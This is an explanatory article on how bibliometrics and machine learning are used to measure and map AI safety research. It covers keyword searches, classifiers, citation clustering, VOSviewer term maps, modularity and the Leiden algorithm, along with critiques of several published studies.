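# Classifying AI safety research with bibliometrics and machine learning

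## How a research field can be sorted from data

AI safety research is, roughly, work on finding and preventing unintended behavior in artificial intelligence systems. Bibliometrics is the quantitative study of publications through their counts, citations, authors and words. Several groups have used bibliometrics, often with machine learning, to measure the size of AI safety research and identify its topics instead of relying on expert judgment.

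Estimates of the share of AI research that concerns safety differ widely. In *Exploring Clusters of Research in Three Areas of AI Safety*, Toner and Acharya (2022), who worked at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), concluded that safety may make up less than 1 percent of AI research. *Still a drop in the bucket*, from CSET's data project the Emerging Technology Observatory (ETO), gives a figure of about 2 percent, based on data for 2018 to 2023. Another group used a language model to process the title and abstract of every paper accepted at three large machine learning conferences, and got 8.3 percent for 2026.

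Growth probably explains part of the gap, since the figures describe different years. But the groups also defined safety differently, searched different collections of papers and used different methods to identify safety papers.

### Why the field is hard to delimit

Someone counting papers in an established discipline can start with its journals, or with the subject label that authors choose when they upload a preprint (a paper posted before peer review). This is harder for AI safety because, as ETO points out, the field has no authoritative journal, no single category in the leading research repositories and no widely accepted standard for which papers belong to it. A journal for research on alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to pursue the goals people intend, began inviting manuscripts in 2026. Its papers would represent the field poorly, however, because it focuses mostly on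 theory, rejects benchmark papers and is unlikely for now to review work on governance.

The vocabulary is also unsettled. Toner and Acharya list trustworthy, responsible, beneficial, friendly and ethical AI as related terms, and call "AI safety" a "fuzzy catch-all". People also disagree about what the term should cover. *The risks of expanding the definition of 'AI safety'* (Albergotti, 2024) describes how it had expanded to include human extinction, algorithmic bias and the lack of diversity in generated images. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a researcher who has warned about AI for more than a decade, told Albergotti that keeping AI from killing everyone and making banks' AI lend fairly are separate projects and need separate names.

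The number of papers counted as AI safety research depends on how the field is defined. ETO's definition covers undesired bias, explainability and some work on governance, while Toner and Acharya searched for only three kinds of technical work. Neither choice was a mistake, and ETO's *Documentation* says there is no objectively correct answer to whether a particular article is AI safety research.

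Much AI safety research appears as preprints, institutional reports and posts on online forums. A count of conference papers omits this work unless a conference later accepts a version of it. Forum posts often lack a formal reference list, so citation-based methods have little data for classifying them. Companies also keep some research private, so no collection of publications can include it.

### From a definition to a count

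*How Much Structure Do LLMs Need?* (Camelo-Guerrero and Diaz-Rodriguez, 2026) divides the standard bibliometric workflow into four stages, which are writing a query, retrieving the matching papers, clustering them, and describing the clusters. Studies of AI safety also require a decision before the query and usually a calculation after the clusters are described, making six steps in total.

1. Define the field. Researchers write down what counts as safety research, or adopt somebody else's definition.
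2. Choose a corpus, the set of documents to search or sort. It may be a database of many millions of articles, the proceedings of a few conferences, or an online forum.
3. Retrieve the documents that fit the definition.
4. Group them by topic.
5. Name the groups, usually after reading typical papers and frequent terms.
6. Count. The safety share is the number of safety papers divided by the number of all AI papers in the same corpus and period.

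The order of the stages can change. Some researchers cluster the whole corpus first and look for safety research afterwards, and a study that needs only a total can skip the grouping. In any order, errors carry over into later stages. Camelo-Guerrero and Diaz-Rodriguez stress that the query strongly shapes the whole analysis, because every later stage works on the papers it retrieved. If the query misses a line of research, clustering cannot recover it, and the finished map will not show that it is missing.

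Researchers increasingly use language models to name the clusters. Camelo-Guerrero and Diaz-Rodriguez tested this on 100 published bibliometric analyses. The models wrote descriptions close in meaning to the human ones, but they were unreliable when they had to work out the clusters themselves. They did better when an algorithm had already fixed the clusters and they only had to describe them.

### Three ways to retrieve papers

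The oldest way to sort a field is by keyword. Researchers write a query made up of words and phrases and take every document that matches. Anyone can read the query and run it again. But safety researchers use ordinary words. When CSET researchers searched for work on trustworthy AI, they found the terms "reliability", "safety" and "robustness" scattered widely across AI research. Including such words in a query brings in papers on all sorts of subjects, while leaving them out misses relevant papers that use no more specific term.

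A classifier, a model that assigns each document to a category defined in advance, can weigh many features of a text together. ETO had staff read articles and mark which ones fit its definition, then used those judgments to build a classifier and ran it over the English-language AI articles in its corpus. With a recent language model, researchers can replace much of the labeling with written instructions. Both methods are less transparent than a keyword search, because a classifier's decision on a borderline paper may have no explanation as simple as a matching word.

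To retrieve papers by cluster membership, researchers first use an algorithm to divide a large body of literature into research clusters, which are groups of papers densely linked by citations. They then find the clusters in which safety keywords are common and include every paper in them. CSET adopted this approach as a follow-up to its keyword search because it finds papers that contain none of the keywords. However, it also includes some irrelevant papers and misses safety papers in clusters about other topics.

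### Precision, recall and base rate

Three numbers measure how well any of these methods works. In an invented example, a corpus contains 1,000 AI papers, 50 of them about safety, and a query returns 60 papers, 40 of them about safety.

| | About safety | Not about safety | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Returned by the query | 40 | 20 | 60 |
| Not returned | 10 | 930 | 940 |
| Total | 50 | 950 | 1,000 |

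The base rate is the fraction of the corpus that is relevant (50 out of 1,000, or 5 percent). Precision, which some studies call purity, is the fraction of retrieved documents that are relevant (40 out of 60, or 67 percent). Recall is the fraction of relevant documents that the query retrieved (40 out of 50, or 80 percent).

A researcher who only counts the returned papers will report a safety share of 6 percent. That is close to the true 5 percent, but partly by luck, because the 20 wrongly included papers more than offset the 10 missing ones. If the precision and recall are known, the researcher can correct the count by multiplying the 60 returned papers by the precision and dividing by the recall, which gives 50.

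The raw count is much less accurate when the topic is rare. Suppose only 10 of the 1,000 papers concern safety, and the query performs as before, finding 80 percent of the relevant papers and wrongly picking up 20 in every 950 of the others. It now returns 8 right papers and about 21 wrong ones. Precision falls to 28 percent, and the raw share is 2.9 percent when the true share is 1 percent. Published estimates of the safety share are all in single digits, so even a modest rate of false positives can make up a large part of the count.

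Precision is fairly easy to check by reading a random sample of the papers the query returned. Checking recall takes much more reading. In the first version of the example, the 10 missing papers are among 940 that nobody has looked at, so a reader who samples 100 of them should expect to find only about one.

### What links one paper to another

An algorithm that groups papers needs a measure of how closely any two are related. *A principled methodology for comparing relatedness measures for clustering publications* (Waltman, Boyack and colleagues, 2019) defines the three citation links exactly. Let c(i,k) equal 1 if paper i cites paper k, and 0 otherwise.

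- **Direct citation** connects papers i and j if either one cites the other.
- **Bibliographic coupling** connects two papers that cite the same earlier work. Its strength is the number of references they share, the sum of c(i,k) × c(j,k) over all papers k in the database.
- **Co-citation** connects two papers that later papers cite together. Its strength is the number of papers that cite both, the sum of c(k,i) × c(k,j).
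- **Co-authorship** connects researchers who have written a paper together, or papers that share an author. It shows who works with whom, which need not match what they work on.
- **Text similarity** connects papers that use the same terms, or papers whose embeddings lie close together. An embedding is a list of numbers that represents a text, built so that texts with similar meaning get similar numbers.

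The choice between bibliographic coupling and co-citation matters a lot in a young field. Bibliographic coupling can place a paper as soon as it appears, because the paper's reference list is already complete. Xie and Waltman (2023) note in *A comparison of citation-based clustering and topic modeling for science mapping* that co-citation leaves out recent papers that nobody has cited yet. In a fast-growing field, those could be a sizable part of the literature.

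Specialists disagree about which citation link is best for clustering papers. *Citation-based clustering of publications using CitNetExplorer and VOSviewer* (2017) argues for direct citation, because co-citation and bibliographic coupling are indirect and so should carry less accurate information, and because they can produce too many links for a computer to handle. But when Waltman and colleagues compared the three on papers from cell biology, condensed matter physics and economics, judging accuracy by text similarity, bibliographic coupling gave more accurate clusters than direct citation or co-citation. Direct citation did as well as bibliographic coupling once they also counted links that run through papers outside the set being clustered. This suggests that direct citation had done worse because it had too few links, which is a problem for anyone who retrieves a small set of safety papers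 and clusters only those.

### Given categories and emergent groups

Researchers can sort papers into predefined categories or let an algorithm form the groups. Predefined categories often come from a scheme that experts draw up by thinking about the field's problems. One influential scheme divides AI safety into specification, robustness and assurance. Pedro Ortega, Vishal Maini and colleagues set it out in 2018 on the blog of the safety researchers at DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory. The program of *Safe Machine Learning*, a workshop at the leading machine learning conference ICLR, lists research topics under each heading.

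| Category | What it covers | Topics |
|---|---|---|
| Specification | Defining what the system is for | Reward hacking (exploiting a gap between the stated reward and the intended one), side effects, fairness |
| Robustness | Building the system to withstand disturbances | Adapting to changed conditions, verification, worst-case performance, safe exploration |
| Assurance | Watching, understanding and controlling the system, before and during use | Interpretability, monitoring, privacy, interruptibility |

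CSET uses the same three categories in an introductory brief, with slightly different emphasis. In the brief, specification means that a system's behavior matches its designer's intentions, and assurance means that human operators can easily analyze and understand the system. A scheme like this can include a category for a problem that almost nobody works on, such as interruptibility (making sure a system does not learn to avoid being switched off), whereas clustering can only group papers that already exist. But the categories depend on who defines them. The workshop's organizers put privacy under assurance, while ETO's definition of AI safety excludes most research on privacy-preserving machine learning.

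Letting groups emerge from the data may avoid some of these disputes. *A descriptive, not prescriptive, overview of current AI Alignment Research* presents its clusters as a comparatively unbiased baseline for checking the experts' maps, and suggests that mismatches could help funders spot neglected areas. That is a reasonable use, but the clusters are only comparatively unbiased, because people still choose the corpus, the kind of link, the names and how fine the groups are. In citation clustering, they control fineness with a setting called the resolution, and a higher resolution produces more, smaller clusters. Topic models derive themes from a collection of texts, and in the most common kind, people fix the number of themes in advance. Xie and Waltman warn that too few gives overly broad themes and too many gives many near-duplicates.

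Many studies mix the two approaches. Toner and Acharya used clusters that an algorithm had formed from citations, but they picked out the relevant ones by looking for robustness, interpretability and reward learning. They based this list partly on DeepMind's scheme.

No grouping is known to be correct, so when a clustering disagrees with an existing classification, either could be wrong, as Waltman and colleagues observe. Such disagreement is common. Xie and Waltman compared two maps of cardiovascular research, one from a topic model of 433,642 publications and one from a citation clustering that drew on a wider body of literature. Few topics had more than a third of their documents in a single cluster, and few clusters had more than a third of theirs in a single topic. Xie and Waltman regard both maps as legitimate. They think the topics better reflected society's needs around heart disease,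 while the clusters better reflected small communities of scientists.

Citation clusters can also miss a field that its own members would recognize. *Which topics are best represented by science maps?* (2024) reports that how scientists cite each other is only weakly related to how they define their fields. It describes an earlier study in which a map grouped invasive biology papers by species instead of showing them as one field. The same could happen to AI safety. Toner and Acharya suspected that some reward learning papers had ended up in clusters about ordinary deep reinforcement learning, where their method would not count them.

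## Keyword searches and maps of shared terms

In *AI safety* (2020), Juric, Sandic and Brcic of the University of Zagreb used keyword searches to measure AI safety research at a time when the field had many surveys but little quantitative data. Two studies from 2025 also started with keyword searches, then used software to map the terms the retrieved papers shared.

### Eleven subjects searched in Scopus

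Juric and colleagues divided the field into technical safety, AI ethics and AI policy, and followed DeepMind in dividing technical safety into specification, robustness and assurance. They then chose eleven subjects to search for: ethics, policy, adversarial robustness, interpretability and explainability, fairness, value alignment, reward hacking, interruptibility, safe exploration, privacy, and distributional shift (when a system is given data unlike its training data).

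They wrote their queries for Scopus, Elsevier's database of academic literature, because it offered a reasonable trade-off between volume and quality. They sampled the results and adjusted the wording until about 90 percent of them were relevant. Then they ran the same queries on Web of Science and Google Scholar. They collected the data in January 2020 and focused on papers from 1985 to 2019.

The appendix lists thirteen queries, since interpretability and explainability each had one and there was also a general query for "AI safety" or "safe AI". Four of the others show how much they varied:

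| Subject | Query |
|---|---|
| Interpretability | ("interpretable" OR "interpretability") AND "artificial intelligence" |
| Adversarial robustness | "adversarial examples" |
| Value alignment | ("value alignment" OR "alignment problem") AND "artificial" AND "ethics" |
| Interruptibility | "AI" AND ("interruptibility" OR "corrigibility") AND "risk" |

The main finding was that AI safety research grew, especially after 2015. Interpretability, together with explainable AI, contributed the most to this growth. Adversarial robustness and AI ethics also grew strongly, as did value alignment, which started from a much smaller base. Fairness and privacy grew slightly. AI policy had almost no papers until 2018. Reward hacking and interruptibility still had very few papers, which Juric and colleagues attributed to these topics' focus on long-term goals. They also suspected that some organizations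 chose not to publish such work.

I would trust the direction of these trends more than the relative sizes of the subjects.

The interpretability query requires one fairly common word plus "artificial intelligence". The value alignment query also requires the word "ethics", so it can miss a technical paper on learning a reward function from human preferences. The searches were therefore likely to find more papers on interpretability than on value alignment, regardless of how many exist on each topic.

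The 90 percent figure applies only to precision on Scopus. Juric and colleagues report no separate check for the other two databases, though they note that the quality of Google Scholar's results varies a lot. They did not measure recall, which other researchers have measured for keyword searches for AI papers in general.

Juric and colleagues also left out verifiability, roughly whether people can check that a system meets its requirements, because they found no query that gave sufficiently pure and relevant results. Its absence from the counts therefore reflects its vocabulary, not a lack of research. Mesa-optimization, in which training produces a model that is itself an optimizer with its own objective, is missing because the categories were fixed in advance and none of the queries covered it, although the paper describes it as an important concept for long-term research.

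The journals and keywords in the results raise a further doubt. The journals with the most technical safety papers were *Expert Systems with Applications* (249), *IEEE Access* (237) and *Neurocomputing* (200), which all cover applied computing broadly. Frequent keywords included forecasting (1,289 papers), decision trees (1,017), fuzzy systems (929) and genetic algorithms (738). Decision trees, which classify things through a series of simple tests, and fuzzy systems, which reason with degrees of truth, are both much older than the recent interest in AI safety.

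Juric and colleagues suggest that fuzzy systems were "emerging in popularity" as a complement to deep learning, but their table gives totals for the whole period, so it can't show a trend. Fuzzy systems more likely appear in the table because the queries drew in older machine learning work. For every topic except privacy, they searched all the fields in a record, which in Scopus include the reference list. A paper on forecasting electricity demand could therefore match the interpretability query just because it described its model as interpretable and cited an article from a journal with "artificial intelligence" in its name.

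This is compatible with 90 percent purity if the people checking the sample asked only whether each paper was about interpretability. A paper on a readable fuzzy classifier would pass that check, even if its authors had never thought about AI safety. The journal ranking is only partial evidence, though, because it leaves out conference papers, which made up almost half of the documents.

The study also cannot show what share of AI papers concern safety, because it has no count of all AI papers. Juric and colleagues acknowledge that growth in the number of publishing outlets may have inflated the trend. Their judgment that value alignment is the most important subfield in the long term rests on their own view of the risks, since it was one of the smaller subjects by number of papers.

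### How VOSviewer builds a map of terms

Both 2025 studies used VOSviewer, a free program from Leiden University. Researchers have used it in tens of thousands of publications, according to its *Publications* page. It can map authors, journals or papers, but the relevant maps here are of words. The program groups words that tend to appear in the same documents.

The words can be keywords attached to each paper, or terms that the program extracts from titles and abstracts. *Text mining and visualization using VOSviewer* (van Eck and Waltman, 2011) explains that the program extracts noun phrases, which are sequences of nouns and adjectives that end in a noun, and scores each one for relevance. A phrase such as "natural language processing" scores high because it appears mainly with a limited set of other phrases, while "new method" scores low because it appears with all sorts of phrases. By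 default, the program discards terms that occur fewer than ten times and then the least relevant 40 percent of the rest.

Next, the program counts how many documents contain each pair of terms. Raw counts favor common words, so it normalizes them. van Eck and Waltman (2009), in *VOSviewer*, give the formula for this, which they call the association strength:

s(i,j) = c(i,j) / (w(i) × w(j))

Here c(i,j) is the number of times terms i and j occur together, and w(i) and w(j) are the totals for each term. The result is proportional to the number of observed co-occurrences divided by the number expected if the terms were unrelated.

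Suppose a corpus has 1,000 papers. "Model" appears in 400 of them, "reward" in 50 and "exploration" in 40. If "model" and "reward" were unrelated, they would appear together in about 400 × 50 / 1,000 = 20 papers.

| Pair | Papers with both | Expected by chance | Observed / expected |
|---|---|---|---|
| "model" and "reward" | 20 | 20 | 1 |
| "exploration" and "reward" | 10 | 2 | 5 |

By raw count, "reward" has a stronger link to "model" than to "exploration". After normalization, its link to "exploration" is five times as strong as its link to "model", which better reflects that "reward" and "exploration" both belong to reinforcement learning (training a system through rewards).

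The program then places the terms on a flat map and sorts them into clusters. Waltman, van Eck and Noyons (2010), in *A unified approach to mapping and clustering of bibliometric networks*, showed that one formula can do both jobs. The program looks for the arrangement that makes this total as small as possible, summed over all pairs of terms:

V = Σ s(i,j) × d(i,j)² − Σ d(i,j)

The first part pulls strongly associated terms together, and the second pushes all terms apart. For the map, d is the ordinary distance between two terms. For the clusters, d is 0 if two terms share a cluster and 1/γ if they do not, where γ is the resolution.

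The resolution, γ, is the link strength below which the formula favors separating two terms. A pair in the same cluster adds nothing to V and a separated pair adds (s − γ)/γ², so separating a pair lowers V when s is below γ and raises it when s is above γ. Here s is scaled so that it equals 1 when two terms appear together as often as chance would predict. It is also calculated from each term's total number of links instead of the number of papers containing it, but the idea is the same. If the links in the example had strengths of 1 and 5, a resolution of 2 would favor separating "model" from "reward" and keeping "exploration" with "reward". In a real map, the program has to balance all the pairs at once, so two weakly associated terms can still share a cluster.

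Waltman, van Eck and Noyons clustered 1,242 papers on information science. They tried several values of the resolution parameter and chose 2 because it gave a satisfactory level of detail. This produced 25 clusters of between two and 123 papers.

A map of terms is also limited because its clusters contain words, not papers. A single abstract can contribute words to several clusters. The largest cluster is the one with the most terms, which may not be the topic with the most research.

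### Requiring the phrase "AI safety"

Azmi, Abdul Rahim and Hassan (2025), in *Global Trends and Governance Insights in AI Safety*, searched the titles, abstracts and keywords in Scopus for just two phrases, "AI safety" or "safe AI". They covered 1995 to June 2025 and analyzed 608 documents. The yearly number rose from 10 in 2017 to 86 in 2023 and 198 in 2024, and about 82 percent of the documents appeared from 2021 onward.

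That is a tiny share of AI research. *Scientific Discovery in the Age of AI and Supercomputing* (2025) used 203 keywords to search the same parts of Scopus records and found 5,193,154 AI publications since 2000. The 608 documents amount to about 0.012 percent of that total. The comparison is rough because the 203 keywords include broad terms such as "image processing", but even if the AI total were ten times too high, the share would be about 0.1 percent, far below the published estimates of 1 percent and above. Most of what other groups count as safety research evidently does not use either phrase in its title, abstract or keywords.

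Azmi and colleagues made a VOSviewer map of keywords that occurred at least five times. They describe three main groups:

- ethics, AI governance and responsible AI
- cybersecurity, adversarial attacks and robustness
- existential risk, superintelligence and value alignment

Large language models and generative AI appeared as newer terms. The paper gives the thresholds for including keywords but not the resolution used to group them, so another researcher might not reproduce the same groups.

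The keyword data also needed more cleaning. The table of frequent keywords has separate entries for "reinforcement learning" and "reinforcement learnings", and for "machine learning" and "machine-learning". Splitting a keyword lowers its apparent frequency and can change its links on the map. The table also includes "article", which describes a type of document rather than a topic.

A phrase search can also retrieve papers that have little to do with the field, because one mention of "safe AI" in an abstract is enough for a match. The 20 most cited documents include a review of battery management for aircraft and a method for generating traffic scenarios.

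The phrase also affects who appears to lead the field. The University of Louisville and the University of Oxford tie for first among institutions, with 25 publications each. Roman Yampolskiy, a Louisville computer scientist who has long written about the dangers of advanced AI, also has 25, so he probably accounts for nearly all of his university's total. DeepMind and Google have seven each. This kind of ranking is a poor guide to who does the most safety research, because it favors people who regularly call their work "AI safety" and publish it where Scopus will index it.

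Juric and colleagues' general query used the same two phrases, so comparing the two studies shows how much their other queries added. Azmi and colleagues found 74 documents published up to the end of 2019. Juric and colleagues, whose search ended in the same year, had 3,052 with the keyword "machine learning" alone, about forty times as many. Some of that difference comes from searching all fields, and some papers may have matched more than one query, but the choice of words and fields must explain most of it.

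### Starting from "safe", "robust" and "align"

Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh (2025) took a broader approach in *AI Safety for Everyone*, a systematic review. In this kind of review, researchers search by a stated procedure and then read the results to decide what to include. They searched titles, abstracts and author keywords in Web of Science and Scopus up to November 1, 2023. A paper had to contain a term for AI or machine learning, a word beginning with "safe", "robust" or "align", and a word connected with some stage of a system's life, such as "design", "train", "operate" or "delete".

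This search produced 2,666 unique papers. Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh added 117 more by following citations from 11 well-known papers, to catch influential work outside the two databases. They then screened titles and abstracts, read the remaining papers in full, and kept 383. They excluded papers that were not mainly about AI, were not clearly motivated by a need for safe AI, or applied only to one narrow use.

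They kept about 14 percent of the candidates, so the query was very imprecise by their own standard. This imprecision matters less than it would in a simple count, because people read the papers before including them.

The number of candidates is also surprisingly low. "Robust" and "model" are common words in machine learning, and *Scientific Discovery in the Age of AI and Supercomputing* found 772,250 publications in Scopus for the keyword "machine learning". If just 1 percent of those had matched the rest of the query, the search would have returned more than 7,000 papers. Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh may have applied further limits that they don't describe.

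Their VOSviewer map groups terms from the titles and abstracts of the 383 papers into four clusters. The largest covers people and society, with terms related to trust, accountability and health. Another covers safe reinforcement learning, mostly the control of agents in uncertain environments. A third covers supervised learning, in which a model learns from labeled examples, and includes problems such as noisy data and outliers. The last covers adversarial attacks and defenses.

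| | Azmi and colleagues | Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh |
|---|---|---|
| Corpus | Scopus, 1995 to June 2025 | Web of Science and Scopus to November 2023, plus papers found through citations |
| Query | "AI safety" or "safe AI" | An AI term, a word beginning with "safe", "robust" or "align", and a life-cycle term |
| Documents mapped | 608 | 383, after screening |
| Words mapped | Keywords | Terms from titles and abstracts |
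| Main groups | Ethics and governance; security and robustness; existential risk and value alignment | People and society; safe reinforcement learning; supervised learning; adversarial attacks |

Existential risk and superintelligence help to define a group on the first map, but none on the second. The second map has a cluster about classifiers that can handle bad data, which is not among the groups that Azmi and colleagues describe. The search queries probably explain much of this difference. Papers about superintelligence are likely to use the phrase "AI safety", while papers about making classifiers less sensitive to outliers are more likely to use "robust". The dates also matter, particularly for language models, because more than half of Azmi and colleagues' documents come from 2024 and 2025, after the other search had ended.

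Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh also sorted the papers by hand into eight types of risk, building on an earlier DeepMind scheme. Papers on noise and outliers formed the largest group, followed by those on a lack of monitoring, which include interpretability research. The smallest group, undesirable behavior, contains work on agents that resist correction or tamper with their own rewards, along with the few papers that directly discuss existential risk.

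They argue from this that AI safety is a natural extension of older safety engineering, and that people are wrong to associate it mainly with existential risk. In Tech Policy Press' *From Doomsday to Due Diligence*, Kasirzadeh adds that a narrow focus on extinction sidelines the engineers who are already fixing brittle systems. The review supports the claim that peer-reviewed research covers many practical problems. All 383 papers passed a check on their motivation, so the papers on noisy data were not included just because they contain the word "robust".

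The proportions are weaker evidence because they depend on which sources Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh searched. They acknowledge that they left out most preprints and all discussion on LessWrong and the AI Alignment Forum, websites where people often publish alignment work.

The corpus can matter a lot even when the query fits. The title of *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, a 2016 preprint, contains the exact phrase that Azmi and colleagues searched for, yet the paper is missing from their list of the 20 most cited documents, presumably because it never appeared in a journal or conference that Scopus indexes. Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh chose it as one of their 11 starting papers because of its influence, but they could add it by hand only because they already knew about it. Less famous preprints could enter their review only if a citation trail led to them. Much of the discussion of existential risk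 takes place on the forums, so a review that included preprints and forum posts would probably find a larger share of work on the risks that came last in theirs.

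## How Georgetown's research clusters are built and how stable such clusters are

Toner and Acharya looked for safety research in an earlier set of CSET's research clusters. The current set is the Research and Patent Clusters Dataset, which ETO builds from a corpus of over 280 million publications. The corpus combines The Lens, OpenAlex, Semantic Scholar and the preprint server arXiv, so it includes many preprints that a search of Scopus would miss. ETO has sorted these publications into about 91,000 clusters and shows each cluster as a dot on its Map of Science website.

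### Linking the papers

ETO starts by building a network in which each paper is a point. It links two papers if one cites the other or if their titles and abstracts are similar. According to the code repository for CSET's *Map of Science*, a citation from a paper with N references has a weight of 1/N. A citation counts for 0.1 if it comes from a paper with 10 references, and for 0.005 if it comes from a review with 200. This stops papers with long reference lists from dominating the network.

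For the text links, a model turns each paper's title and abstract into an embedding. The program then links each paper to the 10 papers with the closest embeddings. A paper on an unusual subject still gets 10 links, even if none of those papers is very similar to it.

CSET then puts the two kinds of link on a common scale. It chooses a number α so that text and citations carry the same total weight across the network:

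(1 − α) × total text weight = α × total citation weight

If the text links added up to 300 and the citation links to 100, α would be 0.75. Multiplying the text links by 0.25 and the citation links by 0.75 would bring both totals to 75. This balance holds only for the network as a whole. The cluster a paper lands in probably depends mostly on citation links if the paper has been cited thousands of times, and more on text if it is uncited.

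### Scoring a grouping

An algorithm that groups papers needs a way to tell whether one grouping is better than another. ETO uses modularity, which compares the links inside each cluster with the number that chance would produce. Fortunato and Barthélemy (2007), in *Resolution limit in community detection*, give a formula for it. With the resolution γ added, it becomes:

Q = Σ [ l/L − γ × (d/2L)² ]

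The sum runs over all clusters. L is the number of links in the whole network, l is the number inside the cluster, and d is the number attached to the cluster's papers, counting a link twice if both ends are in the cluster. The first term is the share of all links that fall inside the cluster. The squared term is the share expected to fall there if the links were random but each paper kept the same number of them.

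In an invented network of six papers, A, B and C all link to each other, as do D, E and F, and a single citation joins C to D. The network has two triangles and seven links. Each triangle has three links inside it and a d of 7.

| Grouping | Q | At γ = 1 | At γ = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two clusters, one per triangle | 2 × (3/7 − γ × (7/14)²) = 6/7 − γ/2 | 0.357 | 0.757 |
| One cluster of six papers | 7/7 − γ × (14/14)² = 1 − γ | 0 | 0.800 |

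At γ = 1, two clusters score higher than one. A single cluster scores higher when 1 − γ is greater than 6/7 − γ/2, which happens when γ is below 2/7, or about 0.29. When γ is above 7/3, the triangles themselves start to split. The same seven links can therefore form one cluster, two clusters or more, depending on the value chosen for γ.

CSET aims for about 100,000 clusters when it runs the algorithm. The total of 91,000 mostly reflects that target, so it isn't an estimate of how many topics science contains.

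### What the Leiden algorithm does

Nobody knows a fast method that always finds the grouping with the highest modularity, and a large network has far too many possible groupings to try them all. ETO uses the Leiden algorithm to look for a good one. ETO describes it as generating many random clusterings and picking the one with the highest modularity, but this is a simplification. Leiden builds one clustering and keeps improving it. Traag, Waltman and van Eck (2018), in *From Louvain to Leiden*, set out three phases:

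1. **Local moves.** Each paper starts in a cluster of its own. The algorithm goes through the papers in random order and moves a paper to another cluster if that raises the score. Whenever a paper moves, the algorithm checks its neighbors again, because their best cluster may have changed.
2. **Refinement.** The algorithm takes each cluster it has just formed and rebuilds it from single papers, merging only those that are well connected to the rest of the cluster. It picks at random among the merges that raise the score, with larger gains more likely. Some clusters come out of this phase in several pieces.
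3. **Aggregation.** Each piece becomes a single point in a new, smaller network. Pieces from the same cluster start out together, but they can now move separately.

The algorithm then repeats the phases on the smaller network, moving whole groups of papers at a time, until it finds no further improvement. It can also start again from the finished clustering, and each such repeat is called an iteration.

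Refinement is the main difference between Leiden and Louvain, an older and very popular algorithm. Suppose one paper is the only link between two halves of a cluster. Louvain may move that paper to another cluster, leaving the halves disconnected. Louvain then turns the whole cluster into a single point and cannot split it afterwards. Traag and colleagues tested Louvain on six real networks and found that up to 16 percent of its clusters were disconnected and up to 25 percent were badly connected.

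In one of the six networks, made up of 9.8 million papers from Web of Science, more than 5 percent of Louvain's clusters were disconnected after the first iteration. Someone who treats such a cluster as a single topic could be looking at two separate literatures. The Leiden algorithm guarantees that every cluster is connected.

The Leiden algorithm does not guarantee the best possible grouping. On the Web of Science network, its best modularity after ten iterations was 0.7951, only slightly above Louvain's 0.7911. Traag and colleagues found that on this network it took over 750 iterations on average before an iteration changed nothing. Many groupings of a large network can have almost the same modularity, and the algorithm makes random choices, so two runs can put the same paper in different clusters.

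### Removing unstable papers and links

ETO tries to reduce this variation before it produces the final clusters. It first sets aside papers with little citation information. A paper helps to form the clusters only if it meets at least one of these conditions:

- It cites at least 10 other articles and is more than four years old.
- It cites at least one article, at least one article cites it, and it is more than 1,000 days old.

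ETO also runs Leiden five times with different random starting points and discards the link between two papers if they do not end up in the same cluster often enough. The threshold is at least three of the five runs according to a footnote in ETO's documentation, but only one according to CSET's code repository.

If two papers had a 30 percent chance of being put in the same cluster in each run, and the runs were independent, their link would have a 16 percent chance of surviving if it needed three runs out of five and an 83 percent chance if it needed only one. The footnote mentions only citation links, so it may describe the procedure ETO used before adding text.

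ETO then runs Leiden again on the remaining papers and links, and reports that on average fewer than 1 percent of articles now switch clusters between runs. This is good evidence that the clusters don't depend much on the random starting point, although the rate is low partly because ETO has already removed links between papers that kept landing in different clusters. It doesn't show whether the clusters would stay the same with a different value of γ or a different balance between text and citations, or whether they match the topics that researchers recognize.

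### How a small field can disappear

Under modularity, whether two groups merge depends partly on the size of the whole network, including parts that have nothing to do with either group. Fortunato and Barthélemy call this known weakness the resolution limit, and it matters for a field as small as AI safety.

The two triangles show why. Suppose they stay exactly as they are while somebody adds unrelated papers elsewhere in the network. Merging the triangles turns one link between clusters into a link inside a cluster, which adds 1/L to the score. It also raises the number of links expected by chance, which subtracts γ × d₁ × d₂ / (2L²), where d₁ and d₂ are the values of d for the two triangles. Merging therefore wins when:

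L > γ × d₁ × d₂ / 2

At γ = 1, with both values equal to 7, the threshold is 24.5 links. The triangles are separate clusters in a network of seven links but merge into one in a network of 25.

Fortunato and Barthélemy give a larger example. They arrange 30 groups in a ring, with one link between each group and the next. Each group has five points that all link to each other. Most people would see 30 clusters, but merging neighboring groups into 15 pairs raises the modularity from 0.876 to 0.888, so an algorithm that maximizes modularity well will return the pairs.

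Raising γ above about 1.36 would separate the groups in the ring. A map of science needs a much higher value because its network is much larger. The Web of Science network that Traag and colleagues used has about 104 million links, or 21 per paper. In a network of that size, a single citation between two groups of 100 average papers would be enough to merge them at γ = 1, but not at γ = 50.

Even then, a large cluster could absorb a small neighbor. At γ = 50 in the same network, merging a group of 100 average papers with a neighboring cluster of 3,000 would raise the score if 33 citations linked them. Those citations would account for under 2 percent of the small group's more than 2,000 link ends. Safety papers often cite the machine learning methods that they test or modify, so a small safety topic could easily pass this threshold. This may help explain why Toner and Acharya suspected that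 reward learning papers had ended up in clusters about deep reinforcement learning.

Raising γ further would keep more small fields separate, but it would also split large fields, because one value applies to all of science. Traag and colleagues describe another score, the Constant Potts Model, that avoids the resolution limit. It compares the density of links inside a cluster with a fixed threshold, so unrelated papers elsewhere in the network don't affect the result. ETO, however, describes its clusters in terms of modularity.

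Mistakes in the data can have a similar effect. *Community detection in graphs* (2009) warns that a few false links between two small groups are enough to make modularity optimization merge them. In a citation network, a false link could appear when a database matches a reference to the wrong paper.

### Small clusters, leftover papers and names

After the final run, ETO dissolves every cluster with fewer than 50 papers and moves each of their papers to the remaining cluster it is most strongly connected to. CSET measures the connection by summing the weights of the paper's links to a cluster and scaling the sum by the square root of the cluster's size. If scaling means dividing, a paper whose links to a cluster of 2,500 papers total 0.6 would score 0.012 for that cluster. If the same paper's links to a cluster of 100 papers total 0.2, it would score 0.02 for that one, so it would join the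 smaller cluster.

The minimum cluster size can also make a small topic disappear. Even if 40 papers on making AI systems accept being switched off formed a clear cluster, ETO would break it up, and the papers could end up in several other clusters.

The papers that ETO set aside earlier also join the clusters they are most strongly connected to. About once a month, ETO adds newly published papers, placing each in the cluster it cites most. These papers count toward a cluster's size and growth even though they were not used to form it.

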